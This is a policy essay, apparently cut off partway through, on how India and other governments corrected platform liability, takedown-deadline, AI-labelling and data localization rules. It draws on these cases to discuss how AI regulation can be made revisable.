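# How governments corrected their rules for online platforms, and what that shows about AI laws that can be revised

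## Why rules for online platforms get revised, and the tools for revising them

Since the late 1990s, governments have passed laws that set when online platforms such as social networks, video sites and marketplaces are legally responsible for what their users post, how fast they must remove unlawful posts and, in a growing number of countries, where they must keep users' data. Many of these laws did not work as their drafters expected. Some left harmful material online and others led platforms to delete lawful speech, so legislators, courts and ministries have had to correct them. Governments have now begun to correct their laws on artificial intelligence (AI), which also regulate products that change faster than statutes do.

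### What a platform answers for

An intermediary is a service that carries or hosts what other people post, such as an internet provider that passes data along or a social network that stores what its users upload. When a user posts something illegal, the victim or the state can in principle pursue the author, but the author may be anonymous or abroad, while the intermediary is easy to find and can delete the post. Intermediary liability laws determine how much responsibility the intermediary bears for dealing with such posts. Keller's *Facts and Where to Find Them* distinguishes the takedowns that these laws require from those that platforms make voluntarily under their own guidelines, though platforms run both through much the same systems.

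Laws of this kind commonly rely on a safe harbour, a legal rule that frees an intermediary from liability for users' content if it meets set conditions. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 is a standard example. According to *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, Article 14 of the directive protects a hosting service if it either does not know of the illegal content or, once it learns of the content, acts quickly to remove or block it. The EU's Court of Justice added a test under which the protection depends on whether the service played a "neutral" or an "active" role.

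The Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) replaced much of this regime but kept its key ideas and added obligations that vary with the type of service, according to Keller and Barata's *Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The safe harbour still covers only other people's material. A provider is responsible, like any publisher, for content it develops itself, according to the recitals in *Chapter II*, a copy of the Act from the law firm Hannes Snellman.

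A host is protected while it does not know about an illegal post. Once a complaint arrives, the host stays protected if it deletes the post, whether or not the post was illegal. If it keeps the post and a court later finds the post illegal, the host may have to pay. Suppose a post earns the host one cent and a wrong decision to keep it would cost 10,000 euros. The host then does better to delete the post whenever the chance that it is illegal exceeds one in a million. Asking a lawyer whether the post is legal would cost far more than the one cent it earns.

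Platforms under many liability rules have a sound business reason to overblock, which means removing lawful content to avoid penalties. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) makes this point about firms that follow an "if in doubt, take it down" policy, and expects overblocking most from small companies without lawyers and companies in countries with unclear protections. It acknowledges that much of the public information about over-removal is anecdotal, though academic studies keep adding evidence.

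*Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019) criticises the European Commission, the EU's executive, for celebrating rising removal rates as a sign of improvement. Those rates also rise when platforms delete lawful posts. More conscientious platforms would not fully solve the problem of wrongful removals. Keller observes in *Internet Platforms* that courts and legislatures have left many questions in defamation and copyright law disputed, so private companies can hardly be expected to apply those laws cleanly.

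Rules that require too little of platforms also do harm, because the people hurt by the content are left to bear the losses. In the United States, Section 512 of the Copyright Act has given online services a safe harbour for users' copyright infringements since 1998. ICLE, a think tank that wants the law tightened, argues in *A Roadmap to Reform Section 512 of the Copyright Act* that the safe harbour reduced the services' legal risk and helped them grow, but that piracy remained a problem.

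Much of the argument over platform law concerns how to balance the risk of leaving illegal posts up against the risk of removing legal ones. A shorter takedown deadline, meaning the time an intermediary has to remove content after a valid notice or order, gets illegal posts down sooner but leaves less time to check whether they are illegal. But some changes can reduce both errors. Under the DSA, in the text that Hannes Snellman reproduces, a notice gives the host knowledge of illegal content only if it is sufficiently precise and well substantiated. A host can therefore ignore a vague complaint without putting its safe harbour at risk, but still risks losing it by ignoring a well-substantiated one.

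### Where the data must stay

Platforms also face data localization rules, which oblige firms to store, copy or process data inside a country. The term has no agreed definition, and some writers include any restriction on sending data abroad. In an OECD paper, *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) count only explicit requirements to store or process data domestically. They found close to a hundred of these in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two thirds also barred the data from leaving the country.

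Governments give several reasons:

- They want to protect citizens' privacy.
- They want tax, banking or telecoms regulators to be able to get at records.
- They want to keep sensitive information away from foreign governments, or within reach of their own security services.
- They believe that data and critical systems are safer at home.
- They hope to build up a domestic digital industry.

Del Giovane and colleagues warn that a rule's stated aim may not be the real one, and that a government may cite cybersecurity when it wants to protect local firms. The real aim matters when the government corrects the rule. A duty to hand over records on request, wherever the firm keeps them, may give regulators the access they need at less cost, but it would not help a government that wants to fill local data centres.

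Businesses that answered a questionnaire from the OECD and the World Trade Organization estimated that data localization raises data management costs by 15 to 55 per cent, depending on the measure. Over 70 per cent saw no link, or were unsure of one, between localization and goals such as privacy or security. Because these firms pay for compliance, their answers are better evidence on cost than on whether localization gives tax inspectors access to records.

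### The timing problem

The best-known explanation of why legislators do not get such rules right at the outset comes from David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain and published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution that later gave a reason to do so.

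Control becomes hard partly because people organise their lives and businesses around the technology and then defend it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, rejects a literal reading of the dilemma, which would make all regulation futile, because industrial democracies have cut pollution and made flying very safe. They succeeded where they understood how the harm occurred, even though the product was new, or where a few competent operators could build in layers of precaution. The article finds control much harder where the risk depends on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or where the technology is diffuse and its capabilities poorly defined. Social networks fit that description, and general-purpose AI fits it even better.

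Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the same problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities advance quickly while evidence of risk comes slowly, and policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. But acting too early can entrench interventions that do not work. The dilemma therefore applies to rules as well as to technology, because nobody can fully foresee a new rule's effects, and changing it becomes expensive once firms have hired compliance staff and regulators have built procedures around it. Sometimes the technology changes before the rule becomes law, as when ChatGPT's arrival forced EU legislators to rework their draft AI Act.

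Collingridge wanted regulators to make decisions that people could easily correct, rather than give up. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma seldom go far into the rest of the work. He recommended, among other things, keeping several technical options open, so that no society depends on one, and choosing systems whose performance suffers little from mistakes. On this view, many small installations leave more room to change course than a few huge ones. A legislator who follows this advice will ask whether a draft is right, and also what it would take to find out that it is wrong and to change it.

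### Five routes and five devices

A rule can be corrected in five ways. A court can strike it down or narrow it. The legislature can amend or repeal it. A government can withdraw a draft before it becomes law. The rule can expire on a date set in its own text. Or the authorities can postpone its start date, which leaves the wording unchanged but gives them time to change it.

Each route has its limits. A court can annul a faulty decision but cannot write a better one, as happened with data transfers from the EU to the United States, a history recounted in *Geopolitical Tensions in Digital Policy* (Giardini and Bossard, 2025). Personal data may flow freely from the EU to countries whose protection the Commission has declared adequate. The Commission issued such a decision for the United States in 2000, and the Court of Justice annulled it in 2015, mainly over American authorities' access to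 Europeans' data. The Commission replaced it in 2016, and the Court annulled the replacement in 2020 on the same core issue. The third decision, from July 2023, rests on new American commitments, including a special court to hear complaints.

Governments do not often seem to remove rules outright. Giardini and Bossard counted 81 developments on data localization up to April 2025, of which governments had rejected or revoked six. The count includes drafts, guidelines and enforcement actions as well as laws, and it does not show how many of the surviving rules governments had softened.

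Correcting a rule by any route depends on someone checking how it has worked. Fraas (2025), in *Administrative Initiatives to Advance Retrospective Analysis*, reports that American agencies have analysed the likely effects of major regulations in advance for 40 years but rarely carry out robust studies of their actual effects. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* suggests building the check into the rule itself, so that an agency can test the rule's effect and readjust it. Legislators have five main devices for building in a check.

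A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the burden of winning a vote from the law's opponents to its supporters.

A review clause requires an authority to evaluate a law and report on it by a set date, but the legislature does not have to change the law in response.

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. The regulator can watch a product in use before deciding what to require of other firms.

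A delegated act is an EU measure by which the Commission changes non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The law itself specifies which parts the Commission may change.

A numerical trigger is a figure in a law that brings extra duties into force when a firm or product reaches it. The DSA, for instance, places extra duties on platforms that reach 10 per cent of Europe's 450 million consumers, according to Eurojust (2024), the EU's agency for judicial cooperation.

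In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) doubts that the EU's digital laws can make much use of the revision tools they contain.

### Learning and mere reversal

A government may change a rule because it has found out something about the rule, or because somebody with power wanted it gone. Regulatory learning here means a change in a rule that follows from evidence about how the rule worked. *The lessons of learning* (Bennett and Howlett, 1992) quotes a similar definition by the political scientist Peter Hall: a deliberate attempt to adjust policy "in the light of the consequences of past policy and new information". Hall also graded changes by depth. Giving platforms three days instead of one to remove a post changes the setting of an instrument. Replacing the deadline with a duty to run a fair complaints system changes the instrument, and deciding that the state should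 stop policing that kind of speech changes the goal.

Governments also reverse rules for reasons other than learning, such as lobbying, trade pressure or a change of government. Moyson, Scholten and Weible (2017), in *Policy learning and policy change*, think these causes are often stronger than learning. Ideology, interests and power often override what officials know about a problem, and people who do learn something may not be able to persuade their organisation. In early 2025 an American memorandum listed foreign limits on data flows among the policies that harm US companies, and Giardini and Bossard advised governments to prepare a defence of their rules. A country that relaxed its data localization law soon afterwards might have done so because it had studied the law's costs, because it feared tariffs, or both.

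The distinction is about why a rule changed, not whether the new rule is better. Lobbyists are sometimes right that a rule is bad, and a ministry can study its own mistake carefully and then draft something worse. Several causes can also act at once. For example, a new government that already disliked a law may use an evaluation that had sat unread for years. The election then explains why the law was revised, while the evidence may have shaped the new text.

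Researchers have no settled way to separate these causes. Vagionaki and Trein (2023), in *Learning in Political Analysis*, list coercion, competition, learning and emulation as ways in which policies spread between governments, and report that there is no established standard for telling learning from imitation. Thirty years earlier, Bennett and Howlett pointed out that a change in policy is often the only sign that anyone learned, so it cannot also prove that learning caused the change. They recommended studying a few comparable cases closely, through archives and interviews.

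To explain why a rule was revised, it helps to know who showed the fault, what evidence they had, by what route the rule changed and how long that took. Evidence that appeared only after the decision cannot have caused it. If critics showed that a deadline was too short and the legislature then repealed the whole law, something besides their evidence probably influenced the decision. Judging whether the new text fixed the fault requires data from after the change. For platforms, such data were scarce for a long time because, as Keller notes, reliable information about how companies remove content was hard to get.

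## India's rules on platform liability, 2000 to 2026

India's law on intermediaries rests on one provision, section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000 (IT Act). Parliament has rewritten it once, in 2008. Since then, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has made most of the changes through rules that set the conditions for the safe harbour, and the courts have cut back some of those rules. Most of the changes addressed real complaints, but some brought back faults that earlier changes had removed.

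### The Baazee arrest and the 2008 amendment

The first version of section 79 protected a "network service provider" from liability for other people's material if the provider could prove either that the offence happened without its knowledge or that it had taken all due care to prevent it. The protection covered only offences under the IT Act, so a prosecutor could avoid it by charging the provider under the Indian Penal Code.

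In November 2004 a student offered a video clip for sale on Baazee.com, an auction site owned by eBay. The clip showed two Delhi school pupils in a sexual act. Baazee closed the listing about two days later, after a complaint. In December, Delhi police arrested the site's chief executive, Avnish Bajaj, who had neither made nor listed the clip. He spent several days in custody before a court granted bail. The Delhi High Court dropped the Penal Code charges against him in 2008 but let the IT Act charge stand. The Supreme Court ended the case only in 2012, because prosecutors had never charged the company.

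Bajaj could invoke the safe harbour at trial, but it had not kept him out of jail. In 2005 an expert committee that reviewed the IT Act proposed a new section 79 modelled on the EU's E-Commerce Directive. Parliament passed an amended version with almost no debate in December 2008, weeks after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai. It came into force in October 2009.

The new section 79 protects an intermediary from liability under any law, with some exceptions. The intermediary must not start the transmission, choose its recipient, or select or modify its contents. It must also exercise due diligence and follow the central government's prescribed guidelines. It loses protection if it helps to commit the offence, or if it fails to remove unlawful material quickly after it gains "actual knowledge" or the government notifies it. The definition of an intermediary also became longer and, as Amnesty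 International (2026) quotes it, includes online auction sites and marketplaces, which would have covered Baazee.

The amendment clearly improved platforms' position and fixed the fault that the arrest had exposed. But it did not define actual knowledge, so it was unclear whether an emailed complaint was enough to establish it. It also let the government write the guidelines that platforms had to follow to be protected, so a ministry could later change the terms of the safe harbour without a new Act.

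The same amendment created a second way to get content off the internet. Section 69A lets the central government order blocking on listed grounds, such as national security and public order, under a procedure that includes a committee of officials. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) contrasts this with section 79, which covers unlawful content in general. Much of the later argument is about whether the government may use section 79 to avoid the safeguards of section 69A.

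### The 2011 guidelines and the flawed notices

The ministry issued its first guidelines in April 2011. They required intermediaries to ban a long list of material in their terms of use, including anything "grossly harmful", "blasphemous" or "disparaging". Much of this material was lawful in India. Any affected person could complain in writing, and the intermediary then had to act within 36 hours to disable the material. The rules did not require the intermediary to tell the author, gave the author no way to reply, and set no penalty for a false complaint.

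The government argued that due diligence needed a definition and that victims needed someone to complain to. Critics replied that the rules would lead platforms to remove whatever anyone complained about. Rishabh Dara, a researcher at the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, tested that prediction by sending takedown notices with deliberate, visible legal flaws to seven prominent intermediaries. Six complied, and they removed more than the notices could justify. When Dara asked one news site to delete some of the comments below an article, it deleted all of them.

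Seven companies are too few to estimate the industry's rate of wrongful removal. Dara did not send valid notices for comparison, so the test could not show whether the companies read complaints at all. It does show that large, well-known firms removed content in response to flawed complaints, which fits the incentive to overblock.

Despite this evidence, the upper house of Parliament debated and rejected a motion to annul the rules in May 2012, after the minister had promised to consult. In March 2013 the ministry clarified that companies had 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and start dealing with it, and then a month to resolve it. This eased the deadline but did not reduce private complainants' power or change the vague list.

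### What the Supreme Court changed in 2015

The correction came through a case that began as a challenge to section 66A of the IT Act, which made "grossly offensive" online messages a crime. In 2012 police near Mumbai arrested two young women over a Facebook post that criticised the shutdown of the city after a politician's death. Shreya Singhal, a law student, then asked the Supreme Court to strike down the section. The Court heard her petition together with others, some of which challenged the 2011 guidelines.

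In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, decided in March 2015, the Court struck down section 66A as too vague. It kept section 79 but narrowed it. An intermediary now has actual knowledge only when a court order, or a notification from the government or its agency, requires it to remove the material. The order must also rest on one of the constitutional grounds for limiting free speech, such as public order, defamation or decency. The Court reasoned that companies such as Google and Facebook receive millions of requests and would find it very hard to judge which are legitimate.

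The ruling took away the power that Dara had exploited by sending notices. It came nearly four years after the guidelines were published, and the ministry did not rewrite their text to match for another six. But it also meant that someone whose intimate pictures were online now had to persuade a court or an official before a platform had any legal duty to act.

The Court replaced a vague test for when platforms had to act on private complaints with a precise one, but it left the rules for government notifications unchanged. It did not say how senior an official had to be to send one, what it had to contain, or whether anyone had to review it, and it kept the 36-hour deadline. A notification from "the government or its agency" could therefore still come from almost any official.

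### The 2021 rules, the appeal committees and the fact-check unit

In February 2021 the ministry replaced the guidelines with the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, or IT Rules. It argued that platforms had grown powerful and handled Indian users' complaints badly, and that criminals used them to spread abuse and false stories. Rule 3(1)(d) adopted the Supreme Court's standard that platforms must remove content only after a court order or a government notification, and it kept the 36-hour deadline.

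The rules also let individuals complain directly to platforms again, which they had been unable to do effectively since the 2015 ruling, but only about a narrower range of content. A person shown nude, in a sexual act or through impersonation could complain, and the platform had 24 hours to act. These grounds were less vague than the earlier ones, because a moderator can usually recognise a nude picture of the complainant, whereas "disparaging" could mean almost anything.

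Platforms with more than five million users in India also had to appoint a compliance officer resident in the country, who could be prosecuted for the company's failures, and make reasonable efforts to detect child sexual abuse material automatically. Large messaging services had to be able to identify the first sender of a message, a requirement WhatsApp challenged in court because it would break the service's encryption. Platforms that broke the rules lost the safe harbour, which protected them from liability for users' posts. In July 2021 the government told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost this protection because it had not appointed the required officers.

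In October 2022 the ministry amended the rules to set up Grievance Appellate Committees, to which users can appeal when a platform removes a post or refuses to remove one. The government said that platforms had been ignoring complaints, and the committees gave users whose lawful posts had been removed a remedy that did not require a lawyer. Critics pointed out that the government appoints the members, who would rule on posts about the government.

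In April 2023 the ministry went further, requiring platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting anything about the central government's business that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that ignored the unit risked losing its safe harbour. The ministry said that false claims about official policy cause real harm and that the government knows its own business best. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, arguing that it let the government judge criticism of itself.

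Two judges split over the rule in January 2024. On 20 March the government named the unit at the Press Information Bureau, its press office, as the official fact-checker, and the Supreme Court suspended that decision the next day. In September a third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, broke the tie against the rule. He found that "fake or false or misleading" was vague, that the Constitution does not allow limits on speech merely because it is false, and that the rule treated online statements more harshly than the same statements in print. The Press Information Bureau still publishes fact-checks, but its findings no longer put a platform's immunity at risk.

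The 2023 fact-check rule, like the 2011 list, was worded so vaguely that it could be applied to lawful posts. The 2011 list let any complainant do this, whereas the 2023 rule would have given that power to one government office. A court again removed the vague wording, this time faster, within 18 months.

### The AI advisory that lasted two weeks

The ministry first tried to regulate AI models through an even less formal instrument. In February 2024 an Indian user published an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March the ministry sent large platforms an advisory that required anyone offering an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to users in India to get the government's explicit permission first and to label the output as possibly wrong. Companies had 15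 days to report on what they had done.

Indian founders and foreign investors objected at once that a licence for software would hold back start-ups. Lawyers asked which section of the IT Act allowed the ministry to demand one, and no section obviously did. The advisory also did not define an unreliable model, so it could have covered every language model, since they all make mistakes. Within days the minister said on social media that the requirement applied to large platforms and not to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and kept the labels.

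This was the quickest correction in the Indian case, and it needed neither a court nor Parliament. It is hard to tell what the ministry learned from it, because no model had gone through the permission process and so there was no evidence about how the process worked. The ministry changed the text because of a public outcry from an industry that the government wanted to attract. The objection was sound, but the correction was also quick because the ministry had used a letter, and officials can withdraw a letter in an afternoon and send another just as fast.

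### The Sahyog portal and the amendment of October 2025

Meanwhile the government had begun to use the notification route that *Shreya Singhal* had left open. In 2024 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the Home Ministry, set up Sahyog, an online portal through which central departments and state police forces send platforms removal notices under section 79(3)(b). According to Storyboard18, a media-business news site, even junior police officers (sub-inspectors and assistant sub-inspectors) had been able to send them.

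X, formerly Twitter, sued in the Karnataka High Court in 2025. It argued that section 79 only describes when an intermediary loses its immunity, and that the power to order removals lies in section 69A, with its listed grounds and its committee. The portal, X said, let thousands of officials order removals without either. The government answered that a section 79 notice only informs a platform that material is unlawful, and that a platform that disagrees may keep the material up and defend it in court.

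Because platforms have an incentive to overblock, they will seldom refuse to block content even when the law lets them. But in September 2025 the court dismissed X's challenge. It held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned the 2011 guidelines and did not control the 2021 rules, that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on a free-speech right that belongs to citizens, and that the portal served the public good. Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* reports that X has appealed.

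Less than a month later, on 22 October 2025, the ministry tightened the procedure it had just defended successfully. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) attributed the change to the ministry's own review, which had found a need for senior-level accountability, precise descriptions of unlawful content and regular checks on orders. Under the amended rule 3(1)(d), in force since 15 November 2025, only an officer ranked joint secretary or higher may send a notice, or a director where no joint secretary has been appointed. In the police, the minimum rank is deputy inspector general.

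The officer must now also give written reasons in each notice, name the legal provision, describe the unlawful act and list the exact addresses to remove, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Once a month, an official of secretary rank, the most senior grade in the civil service, must review all notices to check that they remain "necessary, proportionate, and consistent with law", as ThePrint quotes the amendment. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the change made the government more accountable.

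Since 2015, officials of any rank had been able to issue notices, and the notices could be vague. The amendment addressed both faults. A platform could now see which law an official relied on and check whether the post fell under it. This looks like regulatory learning, because the ministry says a review prompted the amendment, and the changes address the points the review criticised. X's lawsuit probably helped by bringing junior officers' notices to the attention of a judge and the newspapers, though the court's ruling did not require any change.

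The amendment did not add a reviewer from outside the government. The digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2026), expected the section 79 route to become "the primary censorship tool" because it is quicker than section 69A and lacks "hearings, independent committee review, or public disclosure". The monthly review does not resolve this objection, because a secretary in the same government reviews the notices after the platform has removed the posts, and the people who wrote the posts take no part.

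Later figures also raise doubts about how much checking is possible. Between March and July 2026 officials sent about 298,000 web addresses for removal, 244,000 of them from states, according to government figures in Mishra (2026), *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*. Spread evenly over India's 28 states and eight union territories, the states' share comes to about 1,350 addresses a month for each reviewing secretary. A single notice can list many addresses, so the number of decisions is lower, but the load is still heavy for an official who also runs a department.

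### Synthetic content: a better label and a shorter deadline

On the day it reformed the notices, the ministry published draft rules on synthetic content, meaning images, audio and video made or altered with AI to seem real. Fake videos of film stars and politicians had been circulating widely, and the ministry wanted viewers to be able to recognise them. The draft required a label covering at least 10 per cent of an image or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip. It also required large platforms to ask users whether an upload was synthetic and then verify the answer. Critics said the definition would cover ordinary photo editing and a label of that size would spoil lawful work.

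The final rules, which the ministry notified on 10 February 2026 and brought into force ten days later, met both objections. A label must now be "prominent", with no fixed size. LawChakra, a legal news site, reports that the final definition is narrower than the draft's and depends on whether viewers would probably take the content for a real person or event. The rules exempt routine editing done in good faith and automatic enhancements by smartphone cameras. Lawful synthetic content that carries a label should also carry metadata that allows people to trace it. According to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech*, the government then gave companies time to adapt their detection and labelling tools, but expects them to be able to prove that the tools work.

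Consultation worked for the rule on labels. The ministry published a draft, people the rule would affect found specific faults, and the ministry corrected them before the rule took effect.

The final rules also cut the deadline for obeying a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three, a change that the October draft had not put forward for comment. The new limit covers all unlawful content, whether or not it involves AI. For complaints about nudity, sexual images and impersonation, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. The table shows the deadlines in each version, with the current figures from MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers on the amendment.

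| Rules in force | Who can start the clock | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 guidelines | Any affected person, in writing | 36 hours; from 2013, 36 hours to acknowledge and a month to resolve |
| After *Shreya Singhal*, 2015 | A court or the government | 36 hours |
| IT Rules 2021 | A court or the government | 36 hours |
| IT Rules 2021 | A person shown nude, in a sexual act or impersonated | 24 hours |
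| February 2026 amendment | A court or the government | 3 hours |
| February 2026 amendment | A person shown nude, in a sexual act or impersonated | 2 hours |

*MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports officials' argument that 36 hours did not help once a post had gone viral. The argument is strong for intimate images, because the harm spreads with every copy, the victim can identify the picture, and few moderators will need a lawyer to decide. It is weaker for the general category, which can include an allegation about a minister or a clip of a protest. For those posts, the platform needs to read the official's reasons, look at the post in context and perhaps ask someone who knows the law of the state concerned, all within three hours, even if the notice arrives at midnight. Germany's 24-hour limit, which became the standard example of a hasty deadline, applied only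 to manifestly unlawful posts.

Singh's article reports critics' prediction that platforms will rely on automated removal and take down satire, parody and political comment along with the deepfakes. It adds that takedown notices must now include reasons, but that there is little chance to contest a notice before the content is removed. The ministry introduced the requirement to give reasons in October 2025, then in February 2026 took away most of the time platforms had to check those reasons.

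The rise in removals that followed fits the critics' prediction, though it does not isolate the cause. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, restricted 28,000 items in India in the first half of 2025, 41,400 in the second half, when the new rules on notices had just begun, and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. The increase is far too large to be noise, and most of the 2026 period fell after the deadline changed. But large youth protests also broke out in May 2026, and the government may have sent more notices, which would increase removals at any deadline. Meta's total is also many times the number of addresses that officials say they sent, but the two figures cover different months, and Meta may count every copy of a post where the government counts one address.

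The two sides also disagree about what was removed. The Press Information Bureau says that most removals over two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. The legal services group SFLC.in found that most of the content removed after the protests was political. Both could be right, since the bureau's claim covers two years of notices and SFLC.in's covers only the aftermath of the protests. Independent researchers could settle the matter with a sample of the notices, but the government does not publish them. Surya and Usmani report that a freedom-of-information request about notices sent through Sahyog went unanswered.

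### What was new in August 2026

The shorter, three-hour takedown deadline had been in force for more than five months when several newspapers reported it as a proposal on 6 August 2026. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described draft amendments out for public consultation, but there were no such drafts. The official statement behind the reports, quoted in PTI's *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026), dated the changes to 10 February. A week before these reports, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a junior minister had told Parliament that the rules had been in force since 20 February.

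An older proposal was already pending. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), published on 30 March 2026, set out a draft rule 3(4) that would require intermediaries to comply with any clarification, advisory, direction, standard operating procedure or guideline the ministry issues in writing about their duties. Each document would have to name its legal basis, define whom it covers and be consistent with the Act. Compliance would become part of the due diligence required for the safe harbour. The same draft would extend government oversight of online news to ordinary users' posts about current affairs.

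The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that platforms could contest earlier advisories or delay acting on them without consequence, because no rule tied the advisories to the safe harbour.

The objections concern who would make the law. SFLC.in asked the ministry to withdraw the whole draft, arguing that the government must lay rules made under the IT Act before Parliament for 30 days, whereas an advisory would bind platforms without any such oversight. It cited the 2024 advisory on AI models as an example of what could become binding. In its *GNI Statement on India’s Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups, also rejected the description of the changes as procedural.

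The draft's requirement that each advisory name a legal basis would have stopped the AI advisory of 1 March 2024, or at least forced the ministry to say where its power to license AI models came from. This is a real safeguard against one of the faults of 2024. But the ministry would itself judge whether the basis was adequate, and a platform that disagreed would have to risk its immunity to challenge that judgment. In 2024 companies could protest at little risk because the advisory had no legal force. If it had been binding, some would probably have withdrawn their models from India in the two weeks before the ministry changed its mind.

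On 22 August an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might adopt the rule on advisories separately from the rest of the draft (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). The ministry had apparently not done so by early December.

### The plan to withdraw the safe harbour

In November 2026 the government was discussing changes to section 79 itself. Officials told Business Standard that they were considering ending the protection for social media services that use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress users' posts (*Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms*, 2026). Messaging services that pass content between users without interfering would keep it. The talks were at an early stage, and the change would require Parliament to amend the IT Act.

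The officials argue that a service which decides what people see "is no longer just a pipeline". One of them asked who should answer for explicit content that an algorithm shows to a child. Their argument has a basis in current law, which already denies protection to an intermediary that selects or modifies the content of a transmission. It also resembles the EU court's distinction between neutral and active services.

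The reported plan is weak because it does not distinguish between kinds of ranking. Nearly every large platform sorts posts in some way, if only to push spam to the bottom, and a service would lose its protection for demoting suspected fraud. A narrower rule could make platforms liable for recommending a post but not for merely storing it. The plan would remove the whole immunity, so platforms would be liable for unlawful posts that nobody had told them about. Their easiest defence would be to delete anything doubtful before a complaint arrives. Since *Shreya Singhal*, the requirement of a court order or government notice has protected users from such deletions.

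Reports of the government's motives are mixed. According to Free Press Journal's summary, The Indian Express found that parts of the establishment worried that algorithms had amplified opposition voices over official messages, and that Instagram had helped to mobilise student protests in July. The paper also mentions a dispute that month after Facebook briefly withheld a video posted by Modi. These grievances concern who benefits from ranking and have little to do with whether section 79 protects users from unlawful content.

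Another influence, criticism from the Supreme Court, more plausibly reflects a lesson from experience. On 15 October 2026, in a case brought by the Just Rights for Children Alliance, the Court said that loss of safe harbour was too drastic a penalty for routine breaches and too weak against persistent ones. It asked for a separate scale of penalties, including fines, with loss of protection as a last resort. Twitter's breach in 2021 illustrates the first problem, since the company had failed to fill some required positions. Fines would let the government punish such a failure without making the platform liable for everything its users wrote. The November plan instead removes the protection in advance from companies that may have broken no rule.

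Officials also want to let victims of deepfakes and non-consensual images ask platforms directly for removal. One official told Business Standard that most such cases now need a police complaint or a court order. But the rules already let victims complain directly to platforms about nudity, impersonation and artificially altered images, with a two-hour deadline since February, according to Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026). If victims still go to the police first, the reason may be that platforms handle complaints badly or that few people know they can complain directly, and a second right to complain would not fix either problem.

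It is unsettled how these rules would apply to chatbots. ANI reported that the minister told Parliament in July that whether a generative AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what it does. A chatbot that writes its own answers is harder to describe as a carrier of other people's content than a social network is, and the government has not said which services would qualify.

Since the 2011 guidelines, users have often not been told who had their posts removed or why. On 2 December 2026 the ministry advised platforms to share government takedown notices with the users concerned, including the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory does not cover orders under section 69A. A user such as Raman Kumar, whose video on caste and the women's reservation bill disappeared from Instagram without an explanation,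 would first need such a notice to challenge the removal. Under the present rules, a platform can ignore the advisory without losing its safe harbour. Draft rule 3(4), which SFLC.in wants withdrawn, would make it binding.

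## Data localization in India and Indonesia

India's rules on where firms keep their users' records developed separately from the IT Rules, which govern what platforms must take down. The central bank issued a strict order on payment data in 2018 and has kept it. The ministry behind the IT Rules spent five years drafting a localization rule for other companies, dropped most of it in 2023, and restored part of it in 2025. Indonesia put a broad rule into force in 2012 and narrowed it in 2019, after many firms had ignored it.

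### The central bank's order on payments

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, which regulates payment companies, ordered them to keep all their payment data "in a system only in India". The order, *Storage of Payment System Data*, covers every detail of a transaction. If an Indian tourist pays a hotel in Paris, the company may also store the foreign part of the transaction abroad. Companies had six months to comply and then had to submit an audit.

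The Reserve Bank said it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the data. The law firm Freshfields points out in its note on the order, *Reserve Bank of India catches the localised data bug*, that a company could not keep the Indian part of a transaction abroad even as a backup. That goes further than supervision requires, because an inspector with a complete copy in India has the same access whether or not a second copy is stored abroad.

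Visa, Mastercard, other foreign firms and the US government asked the Indian government to reconsider, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Indian Central Bank lifts Mastercard issuing ban*. The card networks argued that they detect fraud by comparing transactions across countries. Two American senators wrote to Prime Minister Modi just before the October deadline, but the Reserve Bank did not move it.

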